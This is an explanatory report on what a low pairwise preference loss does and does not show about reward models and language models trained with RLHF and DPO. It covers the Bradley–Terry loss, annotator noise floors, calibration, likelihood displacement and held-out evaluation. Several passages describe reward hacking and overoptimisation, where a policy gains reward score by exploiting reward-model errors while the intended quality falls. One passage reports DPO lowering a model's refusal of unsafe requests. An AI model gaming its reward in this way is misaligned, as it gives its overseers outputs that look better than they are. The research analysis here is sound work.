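# What a low pairwise preference loss shows about factuality, user utility and reward validity

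## How models are trained on pairwise preferences

Language models learn from preference pairs late in training, once they can write fluent text and follow instructions. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which an annotator (a person or another model) has marked as better. Developers use these pairs when they cannot write down what makes an answer good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, calls preference data a "proxy signal" because it stands in for what people want from a model's outputs, which nobody can state precisely enough to optimise for directly.

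Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, usually relied on rewards that a designer wrote by hand. In 2011 two groups independently proposed inferring the goal from comparisons instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces that idea to the present method, known as RLHF. Comparisons require little from annotators, since someone who could not write a good poem can often tell which of two is better.

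The pairwise preference loss measures how well a model predicts which of two answers annotators preferred. It does not directly measure whether the preferred answers are true, whether they serve the people who asked, whether the reward score measures what its makers think it measures, or whether the finished model is more capable. This section follows one pair from annotation through training to examine what a low loss can show about each of these.

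### From a mark to a loss

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example with two answers about the capital of France. Answer A names Paris and adds that it has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. Answer B is the single word "Paris". The annotator prefers A.

Annotators may also record how strongly they prefer a response. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades of preference with no tie, while others offer five with a tie in the middle. Almost every developer reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, as Lambert notes, so "slightly better" and "much better" usually get the same label.

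Either people or a language model can choose the preferred answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes as standard a procedure in which a model already trained on example answers writes both candidates and human labellers choose between them. Other developers have a language model choose, which is cheaper, but *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) warns that these synthetic labels may not align well with human preferences.

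Large datasets mix human and model labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people verified a set of pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for tasks that called for fact-checking and to have a language model execute code to see whether it was correct. Those pairs served mainly to check the reward model. Language models labelled the pairs that trained it in the first stage, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. A second stage, with no human annotation, brought the training set to 26 million pairs. In mathematics, a developer can dispense with judgment and pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. The loss treats all these labels alike, although "preferred" can mean that a person looked up the facts, that a language model chose the answer, or that the answer was correct by construction.

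The next step is to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. Developers often start from the same language model that wrote the answers and add one layer that outputs a single number, the score. The margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. If the reward model gives the longer Paris answer, which was preferred, 2.0 and the shorter one 1.0, the margin is 1.

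A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a prediction about the annotator:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. With a margin of 1, the reward model predicts a probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.731 that the annotator marks A.

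Training looks for the scores that make the observed marks as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the average, over all preference pairs, of the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the mark that the annotator in fact made:

loss = average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

For the Paris pair, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the scores were reversed, with 1.0 for the longer answer and 2.0 for the shorter, the margin would be −1 and the loss would be −log 0.269 = 1.313. Equal scores give each answer a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. Each update adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite mark, 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second, so pairs the model ranks wrongly have a larger effect.

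The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The formula also doesn't include the year Paris actually became the capital, so the loss on this pair would still be 0.313 if that year were different.

### What the scores are for

Most of the interest lies in the language model that the reward then trains or steers, which the literature calls the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual objective as

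maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the policy's answer, π the policy, π_ref the model it started from, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the price of moving. In practice the trainer subtracts β times the change in an answer's log-probability from that answer's score. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 and whose log-probability has risen by 5 counts as 1.5.

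The penalty is used because the reward model learned from answers of a certain kind and may score other kinds wrongly. It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that several recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows learning. They add that dropping it is riskier when the reward is a learned model or a language model acting as judge.

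Best-of-n needs no further training of the policy. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. As n increases, the final answer depends more on the reward model's scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with the pairwise loss and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the objective above, whose best policy has a known form:

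π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is very expensive to estimate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a margin made entirely of the policy's own log-probabilities, measured against the starting model's:

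margin = β log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)]

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1 again, if training raises the log-probability of the longer Paris answer by 4 and lowers that of the shorter one by 6, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313, as before. Lowering the longer answer's log-probability by 2 and the shorter one's by 12 would give the same loss, even though the preferred answer would become less likely.

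A generative reward model is a language model that writes a judgment of two answers and then names the better one. Developers can count how often it agrees with the annotators, as they can for a reward model that gives scores, but a verdict alone doesn't include a score difference between the answers.

### The steps from a low loss to a claim

The conclusions people draw from a low loss can't be tested until their terms are defined. Held-out preference accuracy is how often the preferred answer gets the higher score, measured on pairs not used in training. Factuality is whether the claims in an answer are true. User utility is how much an answer advances the user's own goals, judged with relevant knowledge and over time. Reward validity is how strongly evidence supports interpreting a reward score as a measure of a stated quality for a stated use. Capability is what a model can do on a task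 under stated conditions.

Kaufmann and colleagues say that one benefit of learning the reward separately is that developers can evaluate the reward model on its own. But the claims that matter are about the language model trained with that reward model, which this evaluation doesn't test directly. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Four conditions must hold before a low loss can support a claim about the quality of a deployed model's answers.

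1. The fit carries over to new pairs. A large network can learn the marks on its training pairs without learning what lay behind them. Held-out preference accuracy is the natural evidence here, and Liu and colleagues use a version of it to decide which state of their reward model to keep: the one with the best accuracy on the human-verified pairs.

2. The fit carries over to new kinds of answers. Agreement with annotators varies a good deal with where the pairs come from. One of Liu and colleagues' models, with 8 billion parameters, scores 93.7 on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, and 70.6 on a test built from real human preferences. A policy in training adds to the difficulty, since its answers drift away from those that the annotators saw. Ackermann and colleagues note that nobody can compute the pairwise loss on the policy's current answers without fresh comparisons of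 those answers. Evidence for this step therefore means new labels.

3. The labels track the quality of interest. The annotator who preferred the longer Paris answer may have checked the date, or may have liked the detail. More pairs from the same annotator will not settle which. For factuality the evidence has to come from checking claims against sources, and for user utility from how things went for the user.

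4. The quality survives optimisation. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both seek out answers with high scores, and some answers score high because the reward model is wrong about them. Overoptimisation is the result when the score keeps rising while the intended quality stalls or falls. Evidence for this step has to come from the optimised answers themselves, with some measure other than the reward that produced them.

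Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A reward model that had learned only its annotators' preference for longer answers could predict their choices on new pairs, whichever model wrote the answers, without indicating which answers are true. A score that tracks truth on ordinary answers may stop doing so on answers from a model trained to score highly. A low loss on the training pairs alone establishes none of the four.

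### Rufus-Air, a recipe from 2026

Training now combines learned preference rewards with automatic checks, which need no annotator. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a full recipe from Amazon for turning a public base model of 106 billion parameters into an assistant. The first of its eight stages trains the model on example answers. The next six use reinforcement learning for reasoning, code and instruction following, then for three kinds of tool use. The last stage is RLHF.

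The rewards in the early reinforcement stages are hard to dispute because a program checks each answer. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs the policy's solution against up to 50 tests and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. The last stage covers open-ended requests, which no such program can check, so the reward is the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of Liu and colleagues' reward models. Chang and colleagues put this stage last because they regard a learned reward as the easiest to game, and this order gives the policy less time to learn how.

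They also choose reinforcement learning over DPO here, so that the reward applies to answers the policy itself writes. The 75,815 prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but training doesn't use the dataset's human preference labels. Each reward is the Skywork model's score minus a penalty for overly long answers. The paper cautions that a higher score "does not always correspond to a better response".

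Before settling on those prompts, Chang and colleagues had scored the chosen and rejected answers in three public datasets. The average gap was widest in HelpSteer3, at 6.65 points (9.60 against 2.95), and narrowest in HH-RLHF, at 4.18. The average gap is not the loss, which depends on how the margins are spread, but a reader of those figures alone would have expected the reward model to be most dependable on HelpSteer3. In training on HelpSteer3 prompts, however, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not reliably score the policy's answers to such varied and complex requests. It separated the existing pairs well but gave a poor training signal on the same prompts. This is one team's experience with one reward model, but the second step in the list above allows for this kind of failure.

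By one measure, the run the team kept improved the quality it targeted. On Arena-Hard v2, a language model compares answers to difficult open-ended prompts with those of an older model. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The judge was a different model from the one that supplied the reward, so the gain is more credible than a rise in the reward score would be, but the judge's verdicts are still preferences. Results changed by at most 1.3 points on the tests with checkable answers that the team monitored during this stage, two of competition mathematics and one of instruction following.

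## What the value of the loss tells you

A reward model that only guesses, giving both responses in each pair equal scores, has a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) on any dataset. Raising e to minus the loss gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the reward model assigned to the annotators' choices. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61, and a loss of 0.35 to about 0.70.

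The lowest conceivable loss is zero, but on new pairs reward models rarely get close to it, because annotators disagree.

### The noise floor

Suppose that on every pair three quarters of annotators would choose the same answer, and that the dataset records the choice of one annotator picked at random. The best available prediction gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.75, which takes a margin of ln 3, about 1.10. The expected loss is then

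−0.75 log 0.75 − 0.25 log 0.25 = 0.562

In this dataset, one label in four goes against the majority, and nothing in the prompt or the answers indicates which ones. No reward model can therefore have an expected loss below about 0.562 on new pairs, or an expected accuracy above 75%. Giving each answer a 50% chance of being preferred produces a loss of 0.693, so a loss of 0.58 is 86% of the way from there to the minimum.

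More generally, if a share p of annotators prefers answer A and the reward model predicts q, the expected loss on that pair has two parts:

expected loss = [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + KL(p ‖ q)

The expected loss is the sum of two parts. The first comes from disagreement among annotators and is the same for every reward model. Only the second, the divergence between the true share of annotators who prefer a response and the predicted share, depends on the reward model.

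A held-out loss of 0.40 on these pairs should therefore arouse suspicion. Luck won't explain it on a test set of any size: over 1,000 pairs, the average loss of the best predictor has a standard error of about 0.015. One likely cause is leakage, meaning that the test pairs, or near copies of them, were also in the training data. Another is that the test pairs were easier than the agreement figure suggested. (The training loss can fall below the floor without any such fault, since a large network can memorise individual labels.)

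The figure of 0.562 also assumes that disagreement is spread evenly across pairs. If annotators are unanimous on half the pairs and split 50/50 on the rest, average agreement and the highest possible accuracy are both still 75%, but the floor drops to 0.347. An average agreement rate of 75% therefore puts the floor between 0.347 and 0.562. When the annotator is a language model that labels each pair the same way every time, the floor is close to zero, and a low loss may show only that the labelling model is predictable.

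The difficulty of the pairs depends partly on how developers choose them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work through a case in which both answers come from the same language model, their true quality follows a bell curve, and annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. At one setting, 67.5% of labels match the true order. With the same annotators and ten times the variance in quality, 84.3% do. Applying the formula for disagreement to these cases gives minimum losses of about 0.60 and 0.35. A developer could therefore cut the loss by more than a third by sampling more varied answers, without improving the annotators or the reward model.

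Losses on different datasets can't be compared, because a loss of 0.45 on one may be further from the lowest possible loss than 0.60 on another. Comparing the losses of two reward models makes sense when both are evaluated on the same pairs with the same labels.

### Loss and accuracy

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while the loss also depends on its size. One reward model can therefore have higher accuracy than another but also a higher loss, as these invented cases show.

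| Pairs ranked correctly | Size of every margin | Probability given to the higher-scoring answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.644 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.325 |
| 90% | 3 | 95.3% | 0.349 |
| 90% | 8 | 99.97% | 0.800 |

The reward model in the first row ranks every pair correctly, but its loss is not far below that of guessing because it gives the preferred response a probability barely above one half. The other three rows could describe one reward model with its scores multiplied by different constants. The ranking stays the same, but at margins of 8 each mistake has a loss of about 8. With a tenth of the pairs ranked incorrectly, the average loss is about 0.8, which is worse than guessing.

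A low enough loss guarantees some accuracy. Every wrongly ranked pair adds at least 0.693 to the total, so the share of wrong pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. An average loss of 0.10 means that at most 14% of pairs are wrong. At 0.35 the limit is about half, and at 0.56 it is 81%, which is too high to be useful. Where annotators disagree as much as in the example above, the noise floor keeps the loss too high for this guarantee to help, so developers have to measure accuracy separately.

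### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often annotators make the predicted choice. For example, among pairs where it gives the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance of being preferred, annotators choose that answer 80% of the time. In the table, only the model with margins of 2.2 is calibrated. The first model is underconfident, and the last two are overconfident.

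A reward model can be calibrated and still useless, for example if it predicts 50% for every pair when the two answers are in random order. A low loss requires both calibration and the ability to tell which answer in a pair is preferred, so a high loss alone doesn't show which is missing. Rescaling the scores using a separate set of pairs can help show which, because it can correct general overconfidence but can't change the ranking.

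In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They took the models from the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most prompts come with four answers, one correct. For each prompt, they used an extension of Bradley–Terry to more than two items to convert the four scores into each answer's probability of being the best. They sorted these probabilities into ten bins and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of answers that were correct.

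Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. This correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among individual categories, it was strongest for safety and detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small slip in mathematics can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well there.

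These results concern the choice of one answer from four and don't necessarily carry over to pairs, since the same paper proves that neither kind of calibration implies the other. The benchmark also fixes the correct answer in advance, so a calibrated model there is one whose confidence matches how often it is right, not one that predicts how annotators will split. Thies and colleagues leave to future work whether poor calibration harms the language models trained with these rewards.

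### What the loss leaves undetermined

The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, and both answers normally respond to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Two reward models can have exactly the same loss even if one scores every answer to a medical question 5 points higher than the other. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats rewards that differ by a constant as equivalent.

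The constant doesn't affect best-of-n selection or the best policy under the KL penalty. It does matter if a developer keeps only answers that score above 3, or concludes from average scores of 5 on coding prompts and 2 on medical prompts that the policy is better at coding. Both rely on comparisons between prompts, which the labels don't include. The network does produce some constant for each prompt, because it scores all prompts with the same weights, but a low loss is not evidence that this constant is meaningful.

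Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the offsets relative to one another. Sun, Shen and Ton find no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, but they recommend them for a different benefit. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators should label more of these pairs correctly.

In practice the labels determine even less than this suggests. Sun and colleagues point out that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N. If a prompt has four answers and annotators compare A with B and C with D, those two labels don't show whether A is better than C. The reward model still scores both A and C, using what it learned from similar answers elsewhere.

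The loss can also leave the size of the margins undetermined. If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by a constant above 1 always lowers the loss. Margins of 0.1 give a loss of 0.644, margins of 1 give 0.313, and margins of 10 give 0.00005, all with the same ranking. The loss approaches zero as the scores grow but never reaches it, so the final scores depend on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, which is 1.10 if 75% of them prefer A.

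The scale of the reward matters once you train a policy on it. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β depends on the reward divided by β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models with the same accuracy but different scales can therefore move a policy very different distances from its starting point.

### When correct order is enough

If neither the offset nor the scale of the scores is certain, reading them as measurements needs some justification. Sun, Shen and Ton give conditions under which the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. They assume that each answer has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. They also assume that, across annotators, the difference between the biases for two answers follows a standard logistic distribution. The probability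 of choosing answer A over answer B is then σ of A's true value minus B's, which is the formula the loss uses.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, proves that a neural network trained this way can recover the true reward values up to an additive constant as the number of comparisons grows. The proof requires the true reward to vary smoothly with the network's numerical representation of the text, and training to come close to the lowest achievable loss.

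Two parts of the proof's error bound for score differences limit its practical use. The first is the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is close to the predicted probability. This factor is 4 for evenly matched answers and 101 when annotators pick one answer 99% of the time, so large margins are the least reliable, and Sun and colleagues advise comparing answers that are close in quality. The second is a term that shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions in the text representation and s reflects the smoothness of the true reward. With s = 4 and d = 2,048, a million comparisons reduce this term by less than 3%. Real networks may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem would not explain why.

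They go on to argue that nobody needs the true values anyway. It is enough that the learned reward put answers in the right order:

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) · (r(A) − r(B)) > 0 for every two distinct answers

Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward ranks answers. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is the same whether a developer uses the true reward, its cube, or any other function that increases with it. If only the ranking matters, a classifier that learns to tell winning answers from losing ones, without modelling pairs, can serve as a reward model, and its pairwise loss is of little interest.

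But the true order isn't observable, so Sun and colleagues also prove a bound that, under strict conditions, links the share of pairs a reward model orders correctly to its agreement with annotators. For example, if annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair and the reward model agrees with 99.5% of their labels, the theorem guarantees that at least 70% of pairs are in the right order. Annotators who agree with the majority 75% of the time fall far short of the theorem's conditions. A reward model trained on their labels might still order every pair correctly by learning the majority view, but this bound doesn't show that it has.

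Ranking outcomes correctly is also not enough when a choice depends on averages. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. A safe action always earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of earning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is the better choice if the prize is 11, because it earns 0.5 on average, but the worse choice if the prize is 9, because it then averages −0.5. In both cases, someone who compares the outcomes without error prefers the prize to 0 and 0 to the loss. The labels are therefore identical, and no number of them would show which action to take.

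Reinforcement learning on language models maximises average reward minus a penalty. A cautious style may always get a middling score, while a bold one sometimes gets a high score and sometimes a low one. Which style is better depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. The argument from correct order is therefore stronger for best-of-n, which uses only the order of scores, than for reinforcement learning.

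### The assumed model of choice

Computing the loss requires a formula that turns scores into probabilities of choice, and a different formula leads to different scores. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from biases with a logistic distribution, whereas a normal distribution leads to an older model due to Thurstone. If 75% of annotators agree on one pair and 99% agree on another, the same labels imply that the second difference in quality is 4.2 times the first under Bradley–Terry, but 3.4 times under Thurstone.

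The effect can be larger when people judge a sequence of actions. Knox and colleagues had people compare short clips of a van moving on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost $1 or $2 per step depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these dollar values and drove the van themselves before judging. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

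The true reward was known here, which is rare, so the researchers could test which account of choice best explained the labels. People might prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, or the clip with less regret, meaning its actions come closer to the best the van could have done. The two accounts differ when, say, both clips have a total reward of −2 but only one brings the van closer to its destination. That clip has less regret, so only the regret account predicts that people will prefer it.

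The proper use of the loss is to compare models of choice on the same data. On held-out preferences, the loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. Knox and colleagues fitted only one number in each model, the scale of the rewards, so greater flexibility doesn't explain the regret model's lower loss. The difference of 0.05 per pair adds up to roughly 90 units of log-likelihood over 1,812 pairs, which is strong evidence for the regret model even allowing for each participant having supplied dozens of the labels.

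The choice of account also affected what an agent learned. When the researchers inferred the reward from the labels alone, the regret account produced a near-optimal agent more often than the summed-reward account with small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences. With larger sets, both accounts always produced near-optimal agents. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward account, which without that batch produced agents that did worse than ones moving at random.

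An undetermined constant is also more dangerous in this setting. If the reward is −1 for each step until the van arrives, the best plan is to arrive quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, and the best plan becomes never to arrive. When both clips have the same number of steps, the summed-reward account predicts the same preferences with or without the added 2. A reward model that scores each complete answer once avoids this problem, since every answer receives the constant once.

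The dispute between the two accounts matters less for ordinary language-model training. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note that most such training treats an answer as a single step, which effectively removes the difference between the accounts. They expect the difference to return as language models take on longer tasks. They also found that training annotators, or in some settings just rewording the question, changes which account fits their choices. A low loss under one account can therefore partly reflect the instructions annotators received.

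### Why a falling DPO loss can hide a less likely answer

In DPO, an answer's score is β times the change in its log-probability since training began. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves it unchanged. But the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, answers that nobody compared become more likely.

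Take a prompt with three possible one-word answers, where the annotator prefers "No" to "Never". The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Yes (not compared) | 0.10 | 0.699 |

With β = 0.1, the margin after training is

0.1 × [log(0.30 / 0.60) − log(0.001 / 0.30)] = 0.1 × (−0.69 + 5.70) = 0.50

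The preferred answer is half as likely as before, and the policy now usually gives the opposite answer, even though the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show it in real models. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies to prompts that ask whether it agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on one such prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

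Displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes". The loss doesn't show whether displacement is harmless or harmful, because it doesn't include the words that gain probability.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how language models represent words. Each word has a vector, and the DPO update moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. When the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated or opposite word. For longer answers, the paper uses the model's internal states to compute a similarity score that identifies the pairs most responsible for the effect.

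The harm extends beyond one-word answers. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the fall, and worked better than the common remedy of adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of preferred answers. Anyone who monitors a DPO run should therefore track the log-probability of the preferred answers alongside the loss, and read samples of the policy's output.

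A low DPO loss doesn't even show that the policy assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. Suppose the log-probabilities start at −40 for the preferred answer and −20 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −38 and −28. With β = 0.1, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313, but the rejected answer is still about 22,000 times more likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes the problem in general terms.

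Even with unlimited data, the policy with the lowest possible DPO loss may not be the best policy that the same network could have learned. Shi, Zhou and colleagues compare DPO with the two-stage method, in which developers train a reward model first. They assume that both methods minimise their losses exactly. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour, the two-stage method finds the best policy available, while DPO can produce a worse one. If instead the reward model is the weaker of the two, DPO can do better.

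## What accuracy on held-out preferences establishes

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score on 75% of 1,000 pairs that its developers kept out of training. That result supports only the claim that the model will match the labels about 75% of the time on new pairs drawn and labeled in the same way. If only 75% of annotators choose the majority answer on each pair, no reward model could be expected to do better.

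*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) formally states the usual definition of accuracy, which counts a tie as half correct, so a model that scores every answer equally gets 50%. For an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 72.3% to 77.7%.

This interval assumes that the pairs are independent, and they often aren't. If the 1,000 pairs come from 100 prompts, with ten pairs each, a reward model that gets one pair wrong may be more likely to get others from the same prompt wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between results on the same prompt, the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 357 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±4.5 points.

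The interval also assumes that nobody used the test pairs to choose the model. If eight saved versions of a reward model all have a true accuracy of 75% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 77% on average by luck. This overestimate is smaller when the versions make the same mistakes, but an unbiased estimate still requires pairs that nobody used to choose the model.

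When two reward models are compared on the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree matter. Suppose one scores 77% and the other 75% on 1,000 pairs. If they disagree on 60 pairs, the 2-point gap has an interval of ±1.5 points and is probably real. If they disagree on 300, the interval is ±3.4 points and the gap may be chance. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on disagreements. From a large pool of unlabelled prompts, its method picks the cases on which two reward models differ most and sends only those to a judge for labelling. This uses few labels, but the resulting win rates apply to those cases and don't estimate how often either model is right on ordinary pairs.

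### Four kinds of held-out pair

The phrase "drawn in the same way" matters because developers differ in what they hold out. Each split in the table below also includes the separations in the rows above it.

| What is new in the test set | What training and test pairs can still share |
|---|---|
| Pairs | Prompts, individual answers, annotators, answer-writing models |
| Prompts | Annotators, answer-writing models |
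| Annotators | Answer-writing models |
| Answer-writing models | General habits of style and topic |

A random split of the pairs guarantees only the first row. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses two public datasets that show how much the training and test pairs can still have in common. In one of them, PRISM, about 1,400 people talked with 21 language models. For an opening prompt, a person saw up to four answers and rated each from 1 to 100. Four different ratings give six pairs. If a random 80% of all pairs go into training, a test pair from such a prompt will almost always have at least one of the other five pairs in the training set. Sometimes those pairs determine the correct order of the test pair. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, so a reward model that has memorised the first two orders gets the third pair right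 without having learned anything about quality.

Community Alignment, the other dataset, has a similar problem. Each user picked the best of four answers, which gives three pairs with the same winner. A reward model trained on two of these pairs can get the third right by memorizing the winning answer.

Keeping all the pairs for a prompt on one side of the split removes this help, but the same annotators, with their personal tastes, may still appear on both sides. Holding out annotators prevents that. In these two datasets it also brings new prompts, since nearly all users wrote their own. But the same 21 models still wrote the PRISM answers on both sides, and a reward model can learn to recognise their style. The last row of the table comes closest to the conditions of training a policy, which writes its own answers that no annotator has compared.

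The order of difficulty is inferred from what each split removes, not measured by running all four on one dataset. A test from a new source can still be easier, for instance if its answers differ more in quality. Some developers therefore report results on both the original source and a new one. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, tests its reward models on 2,000 held-out pairs from the dataset used for training and separately on RewardBench 2, whose prompts and answers come from elsewhere.

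New prompts are a harder test when they change what counts as a good answer. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four answers in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one. In a set about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one suits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that always ranked the four answers the same way would score 50% if each prompt's intended answer were compared with each of the other three. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the reward model from Liu and colleagues that scores 93.7% on RewardBench, averages 70.0% on RMGAP. It does adjust to the prompt, but much less reliably than its RewardBench score suggests.

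### What reward models memorise

Even with a careful split, held-out accuracy can overstate what a model has learned if the training and test sets share a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but isn't the quality of interest. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found such a shortcut in a published test of programming answers. Among the pairs written by Claude 3 Haiku, the correct answer was usually the shorter one, with a correlation of −0.62. Always choosing the shorter answer would be right on about 80% of those pairs. They removed the pairs from their evaluation.

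Verhoeven and colleagues looked for shortcuts in reward models by testing what changes when a pair is in the training data. They fine-tuned the same small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset. Each pair was included in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. All of a user's pairs were included or held out together, so that no user's preferences leaked from the training data into the held-out data.

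For each pair, the researchers then averaged the probability that the reward models gave to the preferred answer, once over the models trained on the pair and once over those that were not. They measured memorisation as the difference between the two averages. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the models could learn to rank the pair correctly from other users' pairs. If they are 0.95 and 0.40, the models ranked it correctly only because they had trained on it.

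Most pairs were the easy kind, with high averages both ways. To find out how the others differed, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by what the datasets record about the users and by the differences between its two answers, such as length, politeness, refusal and which model wrote each one. They used a second small network to predict memorisation from these descriptions and measured how much each feature contributed to its predictions. The descriptions accounted for only 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

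The reward models used their capacity to fit easy pairs. In PRISM, the gap between a user's two ratings shows how clear the choice was. The models fitted training pairs better when the gap was wider, but on unseen pairs the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. Ideally, the models would apply general rules to the obvious cases and memorize only the subtle ones. The pairwise loss helps explain why they didn't, since it keeps falling as margins widen on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The PRISM result needs some caution because the training loss included a term based on the same rating gap. The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment without such a term, but the researchers had to estimate how clear a choice was from the few prompts that several users had answered.

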